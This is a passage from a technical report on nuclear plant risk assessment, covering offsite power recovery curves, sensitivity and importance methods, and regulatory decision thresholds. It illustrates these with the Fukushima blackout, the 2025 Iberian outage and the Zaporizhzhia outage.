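| 1E-6 to 1E-5 | Considers it only if the plant can reasonably show that the total is below 1E-4 |
| Above 1E-5 | Does not normally consider it |

Similar boundaries, ten times lower, apply to the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material, which the 2005 study did not estimate.

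One of the 2005 cases falls on the first boundary. Some plants had permission to keep a diesel out of service for up to 14 days while the reactor was running. NRC assumed one such outage every 36 months, which raised the chance that a given diesel is unavailable from 0.9% to 2.3%. Total core damage frequency rose by about 1.0E-6.

The size of that increase depends on the recovery curve, because an unavailable diesel generator matters only if offsite power is slow to return. The table below scales the blackout part of the increase by the ratios from the recovery cases and leaves the small remainder unchanged. These figures are illustrative and based on industry averages. NRC did not run these combinations, and a real application would require rerunning the plant's own model with and without the longer outages.

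| Recovery curve | Increase from blackouts | Total increase |
|---|---|---|
| Outages at running reactors only | 0.84E-6 | 0.92E-6 |
| Baseline | 0.93E-6 | 1.01E-6 |
| Longer allowance for reconnection | 1.00E-6 | 1.08E-6 |
| Actual reconnection times | 2.17E-6 | 2.25E-6 |

With actual reconnection times, the blackout part reaches about 2.2E-6 and the request is clearly in the middle band. But those times do not qualify as a reasonable alternative, because their basis is weaker than that of the potential times. The reasonable alternatives give results just above and just below 1E-6.

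Such small differences around a boundary should not carry much weight, since even the unit affects the comparison. The 2005 figures are per year of reactor operation, whereas the guide's are per reactor year. Reactors ran for about 88% of the time in 1997–2004, so on a calendar basis the baseline increase is 0.9E-6, just under the boundary. The guide also calls for mean values, and the sensitivity cases are point estimates. For the blackout baseline, NRC's mean is 2.54E-6, 15% below the point estimate.

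The NRC allows for this by describing the lines between the bands as intentionally blurry and reviewing a request more closely as the result approaches a line. It is stricter when plants may approve their own changes, and a result above the guideline then does not pass.

For the average reactor, moving into the middle band would probably not change the outcome. The plant would have to show that its total is below 1E-4, and even with actual reconnection times and the longer diesel outages, the total would be about 2.4E-5. Fires and earthquakes would add to that, but the limit is about four times higher. The shift in recovery time would mainly lead to more analysis and a closer review.

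At other plants, the same shift could matter much more or not at all. Blackout damage frequencies in the 2005 study ranged from 5 times the average to about a hundredth of it. If the effect of the 14-day outages varies in proportion, they would add 4.7E-6 at the highest-risk plant with the baseline curve and 1.1E-5 with actual reconnection times. The second figure exceeds the limit above which NRC would not normally consider the request. At the lowest-risk plant, the increase would be about 0.01E-6 or 0.02E-6, too small for the choice of recovery times to affect the decision.

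Working backwards from the guideline often helps. NRC suggests finding the value at which an assumption would push the result past the guideline, then asking whether any credible model would produce that value. If a change adds 0.5E-6 in the baseline, a different recovery assumption would have to double that increase to reach the 1E-6 guideline. In the 2005 table, only the actual reconnection times do that. If the change adds 0.95E-6, a further increase of about 5% is enough, and the longer allowance for reconnection would exceed the guideline. The reviewer can then concentrate on the evidence for a shift of that size instead of settling which curve is right.

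When a credible alternative crosses a boundary, the plant can sometimes change the request so that the disputed assumption matters less, for example by restricting outages to certain months. Scaling by the seasonal ratio would reduce the blackout contribution of the 14-day outages from 0.93E-6 to 0.30E-6 if they took place only between October and April, and raise it to 1.9E-6 if they took place only between May and September. This sixfold difference is larger than the difference between any two recovery curves in the table, and a maintenance schedule is much easier to control than the grid. But the summer figure depends heavily on the blackout of 14 August 2003.

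### How cautious inputs distort comparisons

An assumption is conservative if it makes the estimated risk higher than a realistic assumption would. Conservative durations are safe to use if the result is acceptable even with them. They cause problems when someone uses the model to make comparisons, because a conservative assumption in one part of the model can hide the importance of another part, as the NRC warns.

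Suppose a model cautiously assumes that the battery lasts 4 hours, when it would really last 8. The plant's operator proposes to reduce the water supply for the steam-driven pump from 8 hours to 5. In the model, the pump stops at 4 hours either way, so the change does not affect the calculated risk. In reality, cooling would end after 5 hours instead of 8. If damage occurs an hour after cooling is lost, the chance that offsite power is still off by then would rise from 0.145 to 0.208 on Lee and Kim's curve. This 43% increase does not appear in the model's result because the assumed battery life is too short.

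Conservative assumptions about recovery times can also change how equipment is ranked. Some regulatory programmes sort a plant's equipment into high and low safety significance, partly by its contribution to risk. A hypothetical pump with no role in losses of offsite power, whose failure would add 1.71E-5 to total core damage frequency, has a risk achievement worth of 2.0 with the 2005 baseline. If the analyst used actual reconnection times to be conservative, total core damage frequency would rise and the pump's risk achievement worth would fall to 1.8. With a cut-off at 1.9, that change would move the pump from high to low significance.

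The direction of the error is harder to predict for a proposed change in risk than for the total risk. A cautious recovery curve exaggerates the harm from taking a diesel out of service, because each diesel matters more when the grid takes longer to recover. The cautious battery life in the water supply example instead understated the effect of the change. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a conservative model gives a conservative estimate of a change, and should repeat the comparison using realistic durations for both the before and after cases.

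Adding the risks from different kinds of accident raises the same problem. Analysts often screen fires, floods and earthquakes with simple, cautious models and study only the largest contributors in detail, so some parts of a total may be more realistic than others. NRC announced in the Federal Register (2018) that the latest revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174 expanded its discussion of combining such results. If a result comes close to a boundary, NRC asks the licensee to identify the main contributors and assess how realistically each is modelled. The licensee can then argue that a cautious assumption accounts for the excess, but must also look for harmful effects that the model leaves out, such as extra work for operators.

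## Testing several uncertain durations together

Testing one duration at a time can't show what happens when several are longer than assumed. For example, a storm that damages the grid can also delay the operators who need to shed battery loads.

This example again uses Lee and Kim's recovery curve (μ = 0.44, σ = 1.66), with a 4-hour battery and a 5-hour deadline. The probability that power is still off at the deadline is 0.24. It rises to 0.39 if the median outage is twice as long, to 0.35 if the battery lasts half as long, and to 0.51 with both changes. A reviewer who required a probability below 0.40 would accept either change alone but not both together.

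### Adding or multiplying the separate effects

An analyst who has only the separate results might add the two increases or multiply the two ratios. The table compares both shortcuts with the true answer for the 4-hour battery and a 24-hour one.

| Battery | Baseline | Median outage doubled | Battery life halved | Both | Adding the increases | Multiplying the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
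| 4 hours | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 24 hours | 0.047 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Adding the separate effects of the two changes works well for the short battery but underestimates the increase by a quarter for the long one. With the 24-hour battery, the deadline is far into the tail of the recovery curve. The first change moves the deadline towards the middle, where the same shift affects more outages, so the second change has a larger effect than it would alone. Statisticians call this extra effect an interaction.

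Interactions are larger when two limits apply at once. Suppose the battery and the water supply each last 4 hours. Doubling either one alone doesn't change the non-recovery probability, because the steam-driven pump still stops at 4 hours. Doubling both lowers it from 0.24 to 0.145, an effect that testing one duration at a time would miss.

### What importance measures rank

PRA software usually prints importance measures, which rank the events in a model by their effect on the total damage frequency. Let p be the probability of the event "grid power not restored within 5 hours". The total frequency is then a straight line in p:

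F(p) = a × p + b

Here a is the frequency of accidents that end in core damage unless the grid returns in time, and b is the frequency of core damage that doesn't involve the event. The three most common measures are:

- **Fussell-Vesely importance:** (F(p) − F(0)) / F(p), the share of the total that involves the event.
- **Risk achievement worth:** F(1) / F(p), the ratio from NRC's screening test.
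- **Birnbaum importance:** F(1) − F(0), which equals a, the change in the total per unit change in p.

Suppose a is 1.0E-5 a year and b is 7.6E-6. The table gives the measures for the baseline and for a doubled median outage.

| | p = 0.24 | p = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Total core damage frequency | 1.0E-5 | 1.15E-5 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Risk achievement worth | 1.76 | 1.53 |
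| Birnbaum importance | 1.0E-5 | 1.0E-5 |

Slower recovery raises the Fussell-Vesely importance of the recovery-failure event because failed recovery causes more of the damage. It also lowers the event's risk achievement worth because the event is already closer to certain.

The duration used to calculate p can't be determined from any of the three. A plant with a median outage of 1.6 hours and a 5-hour deadline has the same p as one with a median of 3.1 hours and a 10-hour deadline. An extra hour of battery lowers p by 0.033 at the first plant and by about 0.018 at the second.

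A single duration can also affect several events. The same recovery curve sets the chance that the grid is still down after 1, 2, 4 and 7 hours, and the software ranks each of those as a separate event. A duration with a large overall effect can therefore show up as several entries in the middle of the list. To find the effect of battery life D, the analyst has to combine them:

dF/dD = Σ Bᵢ × dpᵢ/dD

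where Bᵢ is the Birnbaum importance of event i, and the sum covers every event whose probability depends on D. In the example, p falls by about 0.0375 an hour at the 5-hour deadline, so a slightly longer battery life lowers the damage frequency at a rate of 3.8E-7 a year for each hour gained. The formula holds only for small changes and, like any one-at-a-time test, keeps the other durations fixed.

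### Varying everything at once

If only a few durations are uncertain, the analyst can run every combination of values. Testing two values per duration takes 8 runs for three durations and 32 for five. For longer lists, global sensitivity methods vary all the inputs over their plausible ranges.

Morris screening repeats the one-at-a-time test from many random starting points. From each point, the analyst changes the inputs in turn and records how much the result changes. The analyst then ranks the inputs by the average size of these changes, ignoring their sign. If the changes for one input vary a lot, its effect depends on its own starting value or on the other inputs. In the battery and water example, extending the battery life has no effect when the water lasts 4 hours but a large effect when it lasts 8. With k inputs and r starting points, the method takes r(k + 1) runs.

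Rank correlation uses a random sample in which all the inputs vary at once. The analyst replaces each value with its rank in the sample and calculates how closely the ranks of an input follow those of the result. The number of runs does not depend on the number of inputs, but a small sample gives a noisy answer. With 100 runs, a correlation below about 0.2 could easily be due to chance. The method also misses an input that raises the result in one part of its range and lowers it in another, and it does not separate out interactions between inputs.

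Sobol indices divide up the variance of the result Y. For an input Xᵢ, there are two of them:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The main index Sᵢ is the share of the variance that Xᵢ explains alone. The total index Tᵢ adds its interactions with other inputs. Suppose the battery and the water supply are each equally likely to last 4 or 8 hours. Three of the four combinations give a non-recovery probability of 0.241, and the fourth gives 0.145. Each input then has a main index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3, and the remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction. The usual estimation method needs N(k + 2) runs for k inputs, where N is often around 1,000.

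| Method | Runs for 5 inputs | Runs for 30 inputs | What correlated inputs do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of two values | 32 | About a billion | Some combinations may be unrealistic |
| Morris screening, 20 starting points | 120 | 620 | It may test combinations that could not occur |
| Rank correlation | A few hundred | A few hundred | An input gets credit for another that moves with it |
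| Sobol indices, N = 1,000 | 7,000 | 32,000 | The variance no longer divides cleanly between inputs |

Correlation also changes the risk itself. Suppose the median outage is equally likely to be normal or doubled, and the battery is equally likely to last 4 hours or 2. If the two are independent, the average non-recovery probability is 0.370, and there is a 1 in 4 chance that the true value is 0.51. If one storm causes both problems, the average barely changes, to 0.374, but the chance that the true value is 0.51 rises to 1 in 2. It is usually best to make the storm an input and let both durations depend on it. The storm is then independent of the remaining inputs, so the methods work as intended.

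A reasonable rule for choosing is:

1. For up to about five durations, run every combination.
2. For a longer list and a slow model, use Morris screening to discard the inputs with little effect, then run combinations of the rest.
3. If an uncertainty analysis already exists, calculate rank correlations from its saved samples, which takes no new runs.
4. Use Sobol indices when the size of the interactions matters to the decision and the model runs in seconds. For a slower model, fit a fast approximation to it first.

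### Letting a physics code decide

All these methods can work with an ordinary event tree, in which the analyst fixes the order of events and the deadlines in advance. In a simulation-based assessment, also called dynamic PRA, a computer draws random times for failures, repairs and operator actions. A physics code then calculates temperatures and pressures in the reactor and records core damage if the fuel gets too hot, so the deadline is a result of the calculation.

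Idaho National Laboratory compared the two approaches for a blackout at a boiling water reactor. In *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Methods Development Work*, Mandelli, Smith and colleagues (2014) ran 20,000 simulations. They used Fussell-Vesely and Birnbaum importance to help choose which inputs to vary. The inputs included battery life (4 to 6 hours), diesel repair time, the time until grid power returns, and the time operators need to connect the plant's fire pumps to the reactor. This type of reactor has two steam-driven pumps, and either can keep the fuel covered.

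| Outcome of the blackout | Classical model | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A steam-driven pump works, then the fire pumps take over | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| A steam-driven pump works until AC power returns | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| A steam-driven pump works, but no fire pump or AC power follows in time | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Both steam-driven pumps fail and the core is damaged | 0.0033 | 0.0050 |
| Total probability of core damage | 0.0200 | 0.0154 |

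The simulated total is 23% lower than the classical model's, but the differences are larger for each kind of core damage: one is about 40% less likely in the simulation and the other about 50% more likely. In the simulation, the fire pumps also saved the core in 2.1% of blackouts after both steam-driven pumps had failed. The classical model's analysts gave no credit for this because they assumed there would not be enough time.

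The 23% difference reflects different recovery inputs as well as different methods. In the classical model, the grid had a 2% chance of still being down after 12 hours. The simulation used NRC's 2005 curve for weather-related outages, in which that chance is 20%. If both had used the same curve, the difference would probably have been larger.

Simulation has a clearer advantage when a change to the plant alters the physics. In a separate set of runs, Mandelli and colleagues raised the reactor's power by 20%. The fuel heated up faster, operators had about an hour less on average to restore AC power, and the probability of core damage doubled from 0.0098 to 0.0195. An event tree doesn't update automatically when reactor power goes up, so an analyst would have to recalculate each deadline. Mandelli and colleagues then replaced the diesel repair times with an assumed faster recovery from portable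 equipment, which cut the probability to 0.0046, but they warn that this assumption may not match any real plant.

Simulation studies are hard to compare because each uses its own test case. *Development of a Station Blackout Benchmark Case Study* (O'Leary, Nassar and colleagues, PSAM 18 conference, July 2026) proposes a common test case for a pressurized water reactor, but they have not yet published results for it. In the benchmark, the battery lasts between 2 and 8 hours, most likely 6. If the steam-driven pump does not start by itself, operators take a median of 365 seconds to work out that they must start it by hand. Stress multiplies their chance of forgetting to do so by a factor that rises from 2 to 5 as the water level approaches the top of the fuel. An event tree cannot easily include that kind of link, because its error probabilities do not depend on a calculated water level.

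### Thirty-one physics inputs and one recovery time

Another PSAM 18 study shows how much results can depend on a duration that the analysis held fixed. In *Contribution Analysis of Uncertainty Parameters in MAAP5 Dynamic Event Tree Simulation*, Kinoshita (2026) modelled a blackout at the Zion plant in Illinois in which the steam-driven pump also fails. A dynamic event tree branches at chosen times rather than random ones. Kinoshita restored power at four times and compared the results with a run in which power never returned.

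In that run, core damage began after 13,968 seconds, or almost 4 hours. Restoring power at 13,000 seconds prevented the damage. Restoring power at 15,000 or 17,000 seconds was too late to prevent it but kept the molten material inside the core. When power was restored at 19,000 seconds, some molten material had already fallen to the bottom of the reactor vessel, but the vessel survived.

Kinoshita then varied 31 physics inputs across 93 runs without power recovery. Core damage began between 2 hours 20 minutes and 3 hours 57 minutes after the blackout. To turn these times into risk, Kinoshita subtracted 10 minutes and used an exponential recovery curve with a mean of 1 hour. The core damage frequency varied by a factor of 5. (The published frequencies, 6.23E-6 to 3.12E-5, are ten times what the listed inputs give, but this does not affect the ratio.)

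The mean recovery time stayed at 1 hour throughout. The next table keeps Kinoshita's damage times and changes only the recovery curve.

| Recovery curve | Non-recovery probability, earliest damage | Non-recovery probability, latest damage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 hour | 0.115 | 0.023 | 5.0 |
| Exponential, mean 2 hours | 0.34 | 0.15 | 2.2 |
| Lee and Kim's lognormal curve | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1.4 |

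Doubling the mean recovery time raises the risk by a factor of 3 to 7, which is comparable to the effect of all 31 physics inputs together. With the lognormal curve, the risk is 4 to 13 times higher than in the published version, and the physics matters much less. Small differences in the deadline have a larger effect on an exponential curve with a short mean, which falls steeply, than on a curve with a long tail. A study that varies only the physics can therefore be misleading about how much the physics matters.

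### Timing inputs in the SOARCA studies

NRC's State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) model severe accidents beyond core damage, through the release of radioactive material to its effects on people nearby. For Peach Bottom, a boiling water reactor in Pennsylvania, NRC ranked battery duration among the five most important inputs for the size and timing of the release. The others were the chance that a relief valve fails, how far the valve stays open after overheating, the chemical forms of caesium and iodine, and the area over which molten fuel breaches the containment liner. For cancer risk, the most important input was how fast particles settle out of the air.

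Battery duration could not appear in the ranking for Sequoyah, a plant in Tennessee, because the scenario assumes that battery power is lost immediately (Ghosh, Osborn and colleagues, 2018, *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses Project*).

Bixler, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Sequoyah SOARCA Uncertainty Analysis of a STSBO Accident*, used 567 simulations of that scenario to find out what drives cancer risk. They fitted four regression models to the results and averaged the contribution of each input, alone and jointly with others. These are four of the main contributors within 80 km of the plant:

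| Input | Share of variance alone | Joint contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Time since refuelling | 0.208 | 0.038 |
| Risk factor for cancers not modelled separately | 0.059 | 0.029 |
| Pressure at which the containment fails | 0.052 | 0.086 |
| Time to relocate people who did not evacuate | 0.038 | 0.061 |

The relocation time is how long people whose expected dose is above the official limit stay after the radioactive plume arrives. It affects the results more through interactions with other inputs than on its own, so testing one input at a time could make it look minor. It is not among the influential inputs within 16 km, where nearly everyone evacuates, usually before the release begins.

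The exact rank of relocation time within 80 km is uncertain. Three of the four regression models estimate a total index for it, at 0.06, 0.07 and 0.30. A reviewer should treat the order of the smaller contributors with caution when the methods disagree this much.

Time since refuelling matters because the fuel gives off more heat and contains more radioactive material the longer it has been in use. Part of its large effect comes from stopping the simulations at 72 hours. In about 13% of them, the containment was still intact at that point, so little radioactive material had escaped. Bixler and colleagues note that even the simulations of accidents just after refuelling seemed to be heading for containment failure later. If nobody could bring the accident under control by 72 hours, the time since refuelling might matter somewhat less.

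### Cost, and when a simple test is enough

With simple random sampling, the number of runs needed to estimate a probability p with a relative standard error c is about

N = (1 − p) / (p × c²)

Estimating Idaho's simulated damage probability of 0.0154 with an error of 5% takes about 26,000 runs. If each run takes an hour, that is three years on one processor or 11 days on a hundred. Estimating a probability of one in a million with the same error would take 400 million runs. Analysts therefore usually start the simulation with the grid already down, or sample the rare failures more often and weight the results to correct for this.

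Simulations run much faster without the reactor physics. George-Williams and colleagues simulated only the power supplies at the Maanshan plant. Their simulation took about 3 hours on one processor, with a target error of 5% in the probability of a blackout. It also estimates the chance of a second blackout after power first returns, a possibility that standard event trees exclude.

An analyst who needs only a range can use far fewer runs. With 95% confidence, the lowest and highest results from 93 random runs span at least 95% of possible results, however many inputs vary, which is why Kinoshita used 93. That is enough to show the spread, but with 31 inputs it amounts to only three runs per input, which is weak evidence for ranking them.

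Often the analyst needs only one run, with every doubtful duration set to its worst credible value (long outages, slow repairs and short backups). In the importance example, doubling the median outage and halving the battery life raises the total from 1.0E-5 to about 1.3E-5 a year. If the decision would be the same at 1.3E-5, the analyst doesn't need to test those two durations further. This works only if the analyst knows which direction is worse for each duration.

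If the worst case would change the decision, an analyst can run the combinations to find which durations are responsible. Full simulation is justified when the deadline depends on the physics, as with a power increase, or when the order of events changes what operators can do next. For a single recovery curve and a known deadline, a spreadsheet gives the same answer.

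## Outages longer than the record and causes that also block recovery

A recovery curve summarizes past outages, most of which left the plant's equipment and the roads around it intact. For two decades, Japanese regulators and utilities assumed that power would return quickly after any outage. In 2011, a tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi destroyed generators and wiring and left the site too damaged for quick repairs.

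### The 30-minute blackout

In 1990 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission issued nuclear plant design guidelines, which The Japan Times obtained after the accident. Guideline 27 required a plant to shut down safely and keep its reactor cool through a "short-term" loss of all AC power. A note added that "no particular considerations are necessary" for a long-term loss, because operators could expect to repair the transmission lines or the emergency supply. A spokesman for the commission said the guidelines weren't binding, but Kenzo Miya, a nuclear expert at the University of Tokyo, said utilities had to follow them strictly to get permission to build.

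*Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?* (Miyasaka, 2021) traces the requirement to guidelines from 1977 and explains that "short-term" meant at least 30 minutes. The commentary on Guideline 27 allowed designers to ignore a total loss of AC power if the emergency supply was reliable enough.

A commission working group reconsidered the guideline in 1992. That October, according to The Japan Times, the commission's secretariat asked utilities to "write a composition" on why plants need not prepare for blackouts longer than 30 minutes. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, cited the reliability of its emergency power sources. Kansai Electric Power replied that the risk was extremely low. The commission accepted TEPCO's argument and left the guideline unchanged.

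The working group reported in June 1993 that a blackout was very unlikely to become a severe accident in Japan, because outside power would return quickly. In the same report, the group noted that the United States and France required plants to prepare for long blackouts, and it recommended estimating blackout risk separately for each plant.

In December 1999, high winds and an incoming tide flooded the Blayais plant near Bordeaux, France, disabling pumps and power distribution equipment. Miyasaka reports that the plant's operator, EDF, then lengthened the blackout assumed in its accident scenarios from one day to three.

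### Eleven days at Fukushima

The earthquake at 14:46 on 11 March 2011 cut off all outside power to Fukushima Daiichi. The emergency diesels started, but about an hour later a 14-metre tsunami flooded the site, and the reactors in Units 1, 2 and 3 later melted down. According to Okamoto (2021), in *Discussion on Station Blackout*, Units 1 and 2 lost their generators, batteries and the power panels that distribute electricity to pumps and instruments. Unit 3 kept some battery power, but staff could not recharge the batteries before they ran out.

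TEPCO brought an outside line to a backup substation on 18 March and energized the first panel at Unit 2 at 15:46 on 20 March, nine days after the earthquake. Outside power reached the Unit 3 control room at 13:43 on 22 March, almost eleven days after the earthquake, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *lights on at unit 3*. TEPCO announced the same day that all six reactors had an external connection (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *All 6 Fukushima reactors reconnected to external power*, 2011).

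Restoring cooling took even longer because seawater had damaged the pumps at Units 1 and 2. Work was furthest along at Unit 2, but according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA's) *Status of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant* (2011), engineers there were still checking components on 22 March before switching them on. The IAEA could not estimate when the equipment would work. The recovery time for this outage is therefore about seven days if measured to power at the substation, nine days to power at the panel, and longer to a working pump.

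Recovery can be much faster if a panel survives. In March 2001, salty fog cut both outside power supplies to a reactor at Maanshan in Taiwan. A fault in a panel blocked one emergency generator, and the other failed to start. Staff ended the blackout in about two hours by connecting a spare generator to the side of the electrical system that still worked. Okamoto points out that a spare generator can't help this way if the panels it would feed are destroyed.

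The tsunami also shortened the time available for recovery. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which can cool the reactor without AC power, but its valves closed automatically when the batteries failed. According to the IAEA's report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), operators did not notice the closure, and staff in the emergency centre believed the condenser was still running. A risk model that assumed a fixed backup duration would have credited this cooling for hours.

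### What the plant's risk assessments had assumed

TEPCO had published PRA results for each unit in its ten-yearly safety reviews:

| Unit | Year of review | Core damage frequency per year | Part due to blackouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2010 | 3.9E-8 | 2.5E-9 (6%) |
| 2 | 2001 | 9.9E-8 | 4.3E-8 (44%) |
| 3 | 2006 | 1.3E-7 | 2.1E-8 (16%) |
| 4 | 2008 | 1.6E-7 | 4.0E-8 (25%) |

The blackout figure for Unit 1 amounts to one core damage accident in 400 million years. The American fleet average in 2005 was 1,200 times higher.

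IAEA gives two reasons for the low blackout figures. The assessments assumed a 95% chance that outside power would return within 30 minutes, and they assumed that a unit could draw power from a neighbouring unit. On Lee and Kim's curve for American switchyard outages, only 25% end within 30 minutes. The Japanese grid may have recovered faster than the American one, but assuming such a large difference required strong evidence. IAEA says that the total core damage frequencies were at least a hundred times lower than those of similar reactors elsewhere, and that TEPCO should have investigated why.

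A better recovery curve would have fixed only part of the problem, because the assessments covered only accidents that began with a fault inside a single unit. They left out earthquakes, floods and any event that hit several units together, when neighbouring units have no power to supply.

According to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, from the Japanese government's inquiry, TEPCO separately estimated that a tsunami too high for the plant's design would occur with a frequency of around 1E-4 a year, and concluded that the risk was not high. But the generators, batteries and panels were mostly in the lower levels of the turbine buildings. If only one such tsunami in ten had flooded them and led to core damage, the resulting frequency of 1E-5 a year would have been 4,000 times the blackout figure for Unit 1.

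The inquiry also interviewed seismologists, who described a widespread belief before 2011 that earthquakes repeat past patterns and that what had not happened before would not happen. Treating the longest recorded outage as the longest possible one is a similar mistake.

### When the cause of the blackout also delays recovery

The Fukushima assessments made two errors about recovery. They underestimated the tail of the recovery curve, meaning the share of outages that last a long time. They also treated the length of an outage as independent of whatever had disabled the generators, an error that can remain even after an analyst corrects the tail.

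To avoid it, the analyst calculates the non-recovery probability separately for each type of initiating event e:

f(core damage) = Σ f_e × P(G | e) × P(T > D_e | G, e)

Here f_e is the frequency of event e, G means that the plant's emergency generators have failed, T is the recovery time, and D_e is the deadline after that event. The last term is the probability that power stays off past the deadline, given both the event and the failed generators. A model that assumes independence replaces this term with the average non-recovery probability for all outages.

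Suppose a plant has 0.03 ordinary outages a year. Its generators fail in 0.15% of them, and recovery then follows Lee and Kim's curve. Floods also cut off outside power 1E-4 times a year. They disable the generators 90% of the time, and power then stays off past the deadline 95% of the time. As before, core damage follows 1 hour after the battery runs out.

| Core damage frequency per year | 4-hour battery | 24-hour battery |
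|---|---|---|
| From ordinary outages | 1.1E-5 | 0.2E-5 |
| From floods | 8.6E-5 | 8.6E-5 |
| Correct total | 9.6E-5 | 8.8E-5 |
| Total if recovery is independent of the cause | 3.3E-5 | 0.7E-5 |

Assuming independence understates the total by a factor of 3 with the small battery and 13 with the large one. It also makes the large battery appear to remove about 80% of the risk that remains with the small one, when it removes only 9% because it does little against floods.

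A reviewer would not find this error by checking the recovery curve, because floods cause only 1 in 300 of the outages and including them raises the average probability of non-recovery at 5 hours only from 0.240 to 0.242. But floods cause two-thirds of the blackouts, the only outages for which this probability matters. To find the error, the reviewer has to ask what disabled the generators and whether the same event would also damage the lines and panels or keep repair crews away.

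Sorting outages by cause, as American studies do, helps with storms. Floods are harder to model because the hazard changes during the accident. Water might block an access road for ten hours and then drain away, so the time needed for a repair depends on when the repair starts. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A mechanistic model of a PWR-based nuclear power plant*, argue that conventional event trees and fault trees may not represent such conditions accurately. An analyst who keeps the event tree can at least give severe floods and earthquakes their own branches, with no credit for recovery until someone has shown how crews would reach the equipment.

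### Beyond the longest outage on record

The shape of the recovery curve matters more as the deadline lengthens. All four curves below have a median of about 1.6 hours. The first two rows are lognormal curves, and the other two curves have the same value at 5 hours as the first row. One of these is a Weibull curve, the type NRC used for diesel repairs. The other follows a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a long duration roughly halves each time the duration doubles.

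| Probability that the outage lasts longer than | 5 hours | 25 hours | 73 hours | 217 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, μ = 0.44, σ = 1.66 | 0.24 | 0.047 | 0.010 | 0.0015 |
| Lognormal, μ = 0.44, σ = 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.010 | 0.0007 | 0.00002 |
| Weibull | 0.24 | 0.022 | 0.0006 | 0.0000005 |
| Power law | 0.24 | 0.062 | 0.023 | 0.008 |

Lowering σ from 1.66 to 1.2 reduces the non-recovery probability by about a third at 5 hours but by a factor of 15 at 73 hours. The Weibull and power-law curves agree at 5 hours but differ by a factor of more than 10,000 at 217 hours, when TEPCO energized the first panel at Fukushima.

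Outage records can rarely show which tail is right. Johnson and Ma's four curves are based on 85 outages in total. If 85 outages followed the first lognormal curve, there would be a 42% chance that none lasted longer than 73 hours, compared with 14% under the power law. An analyst who had seen no such outage among 85 could say with 95% confidence only that the probability of an outage lasting that long was below about 3.5%, which is higher than any value in the 73-hour column.

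The National Academies note that large blackouts happen much more often than a normal distribution predicts, which is a general reason to be wary of thin-tailed curves. Long outages also tend to have different causes from short ones, so a curve fitted mainly to outages from tripped breakers may poorly predict how long it takes to rebuild a switchyard. For deadlines beyond the longest relevant outage, an analyst should report results for several curves that fit the data about equally well.

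### Two long outages in 2025

The power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, records that Portugal's transmission grid was back by 00:22 the next day and Spain's by about 04:00. Restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and about 15.5 hours in Spain.

Johnson and Ma's curve for grid-related losses puts about 4% of outages above 15.5 hours. The Spanish outage lasted longer than any in the data behind that curve, where the longest is 11 hours, but one such case doesn't show that the curve's tail is wrong. The comparison is also imperfect because the Spanish figure is the time until the whole transmission grid was restored, and power can reach a nuclear plant's switchyard hours earlier.

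The outage at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine was far longer. The plant, which Russian forces have occupied since 2022, lost its last outside power line on 23 September 2025 and relied on emergency diesels until a line was restored on 23 October. On Johnson and Ma's curves, the chance of an outage longer than 30 days is about 1 in 430,000 for grid-related losses and 1 in 120 for weather-related ones. These probabilities mean little here because the curves were not built from wartime data.

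Repair crews at Zaporizhzhia had to wait for local ceasefires before they could work on the lines, so the length of the outage depended on the fighting and negotiations as well as the repairs. Adding this outage to a peacetime recovery curve would exaggerate the chance of a month-long outage at a plant in Ohio, for example. An assessment of a plant near a possible war zone should treat attack as a separate initiating event with its own recovery times.

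The reactors at Zaporizhzhia had also produced no electricity since 2022, so their fuel gave off much less heat than fuel in a reactor that has just shut down. Staff would have had longer to respond if the generators had failed.

The outage is more useful as evidence about mission times. At a failure rate of 0.001 per hour, a single diesel has a 98% chance of running for 24 hours but only a 49% chance of running for 30 days. A plant needs spare generators, mechanics who can repair them and regular fuel deliveries to get through a month on diesels, and a model with a 24-hour mission time leaves all of these out.

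### Spent fuel pools and solar storms

Used fuel gives off heat for years after it leaves the reactor, so plants store it under water in cooled pools. If the cooling stops, the water warms, boils and eventually uncovers the fuel, which can then overheat and release radioactive material.

Consider a pool that holds 1,200 tonnes of water at 30°C, with 700 tonnes of it above the fuel. Heating the water to boiling takes about 0.35 million megajoules (MJ), and boiling off the 700 tonnes takes another 1.58 million MJ. Ignoring heat losses and leaks, the deadline depends on the heat from the fuel:

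| Heat from the fuel | Time until the water reaches the top of the fuel |
|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 22 days |
| 2.5 megawatts | 9 days |
| 8 megawatts | 2.8 days |

The last row might describe a pool that has just received all the fuel from a reactor. An earthquake that cracked the pool would shorten all three times.

The choice of curve matters even more with a 22-day deadline. The chance of a longer outage is about 1 in 4,700 on the first lognormal curve, 1 in 290 on the power law, and 1 in 100 billion on the Weibull. The analyst has to consider what could keep power off for weeks.

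A severe solar storm might cause an outage longer than any in the outage data. It disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long transmission lines and into the transformers at their ends. In March 1989 a storm shut down the grid in Quebec, and most customers had power again in about nine hours. A stronger storm might destroy many large transformers at once, and replacing one can take a year or more. The data on ordinary outages contain almost no information about how likely such damage is.

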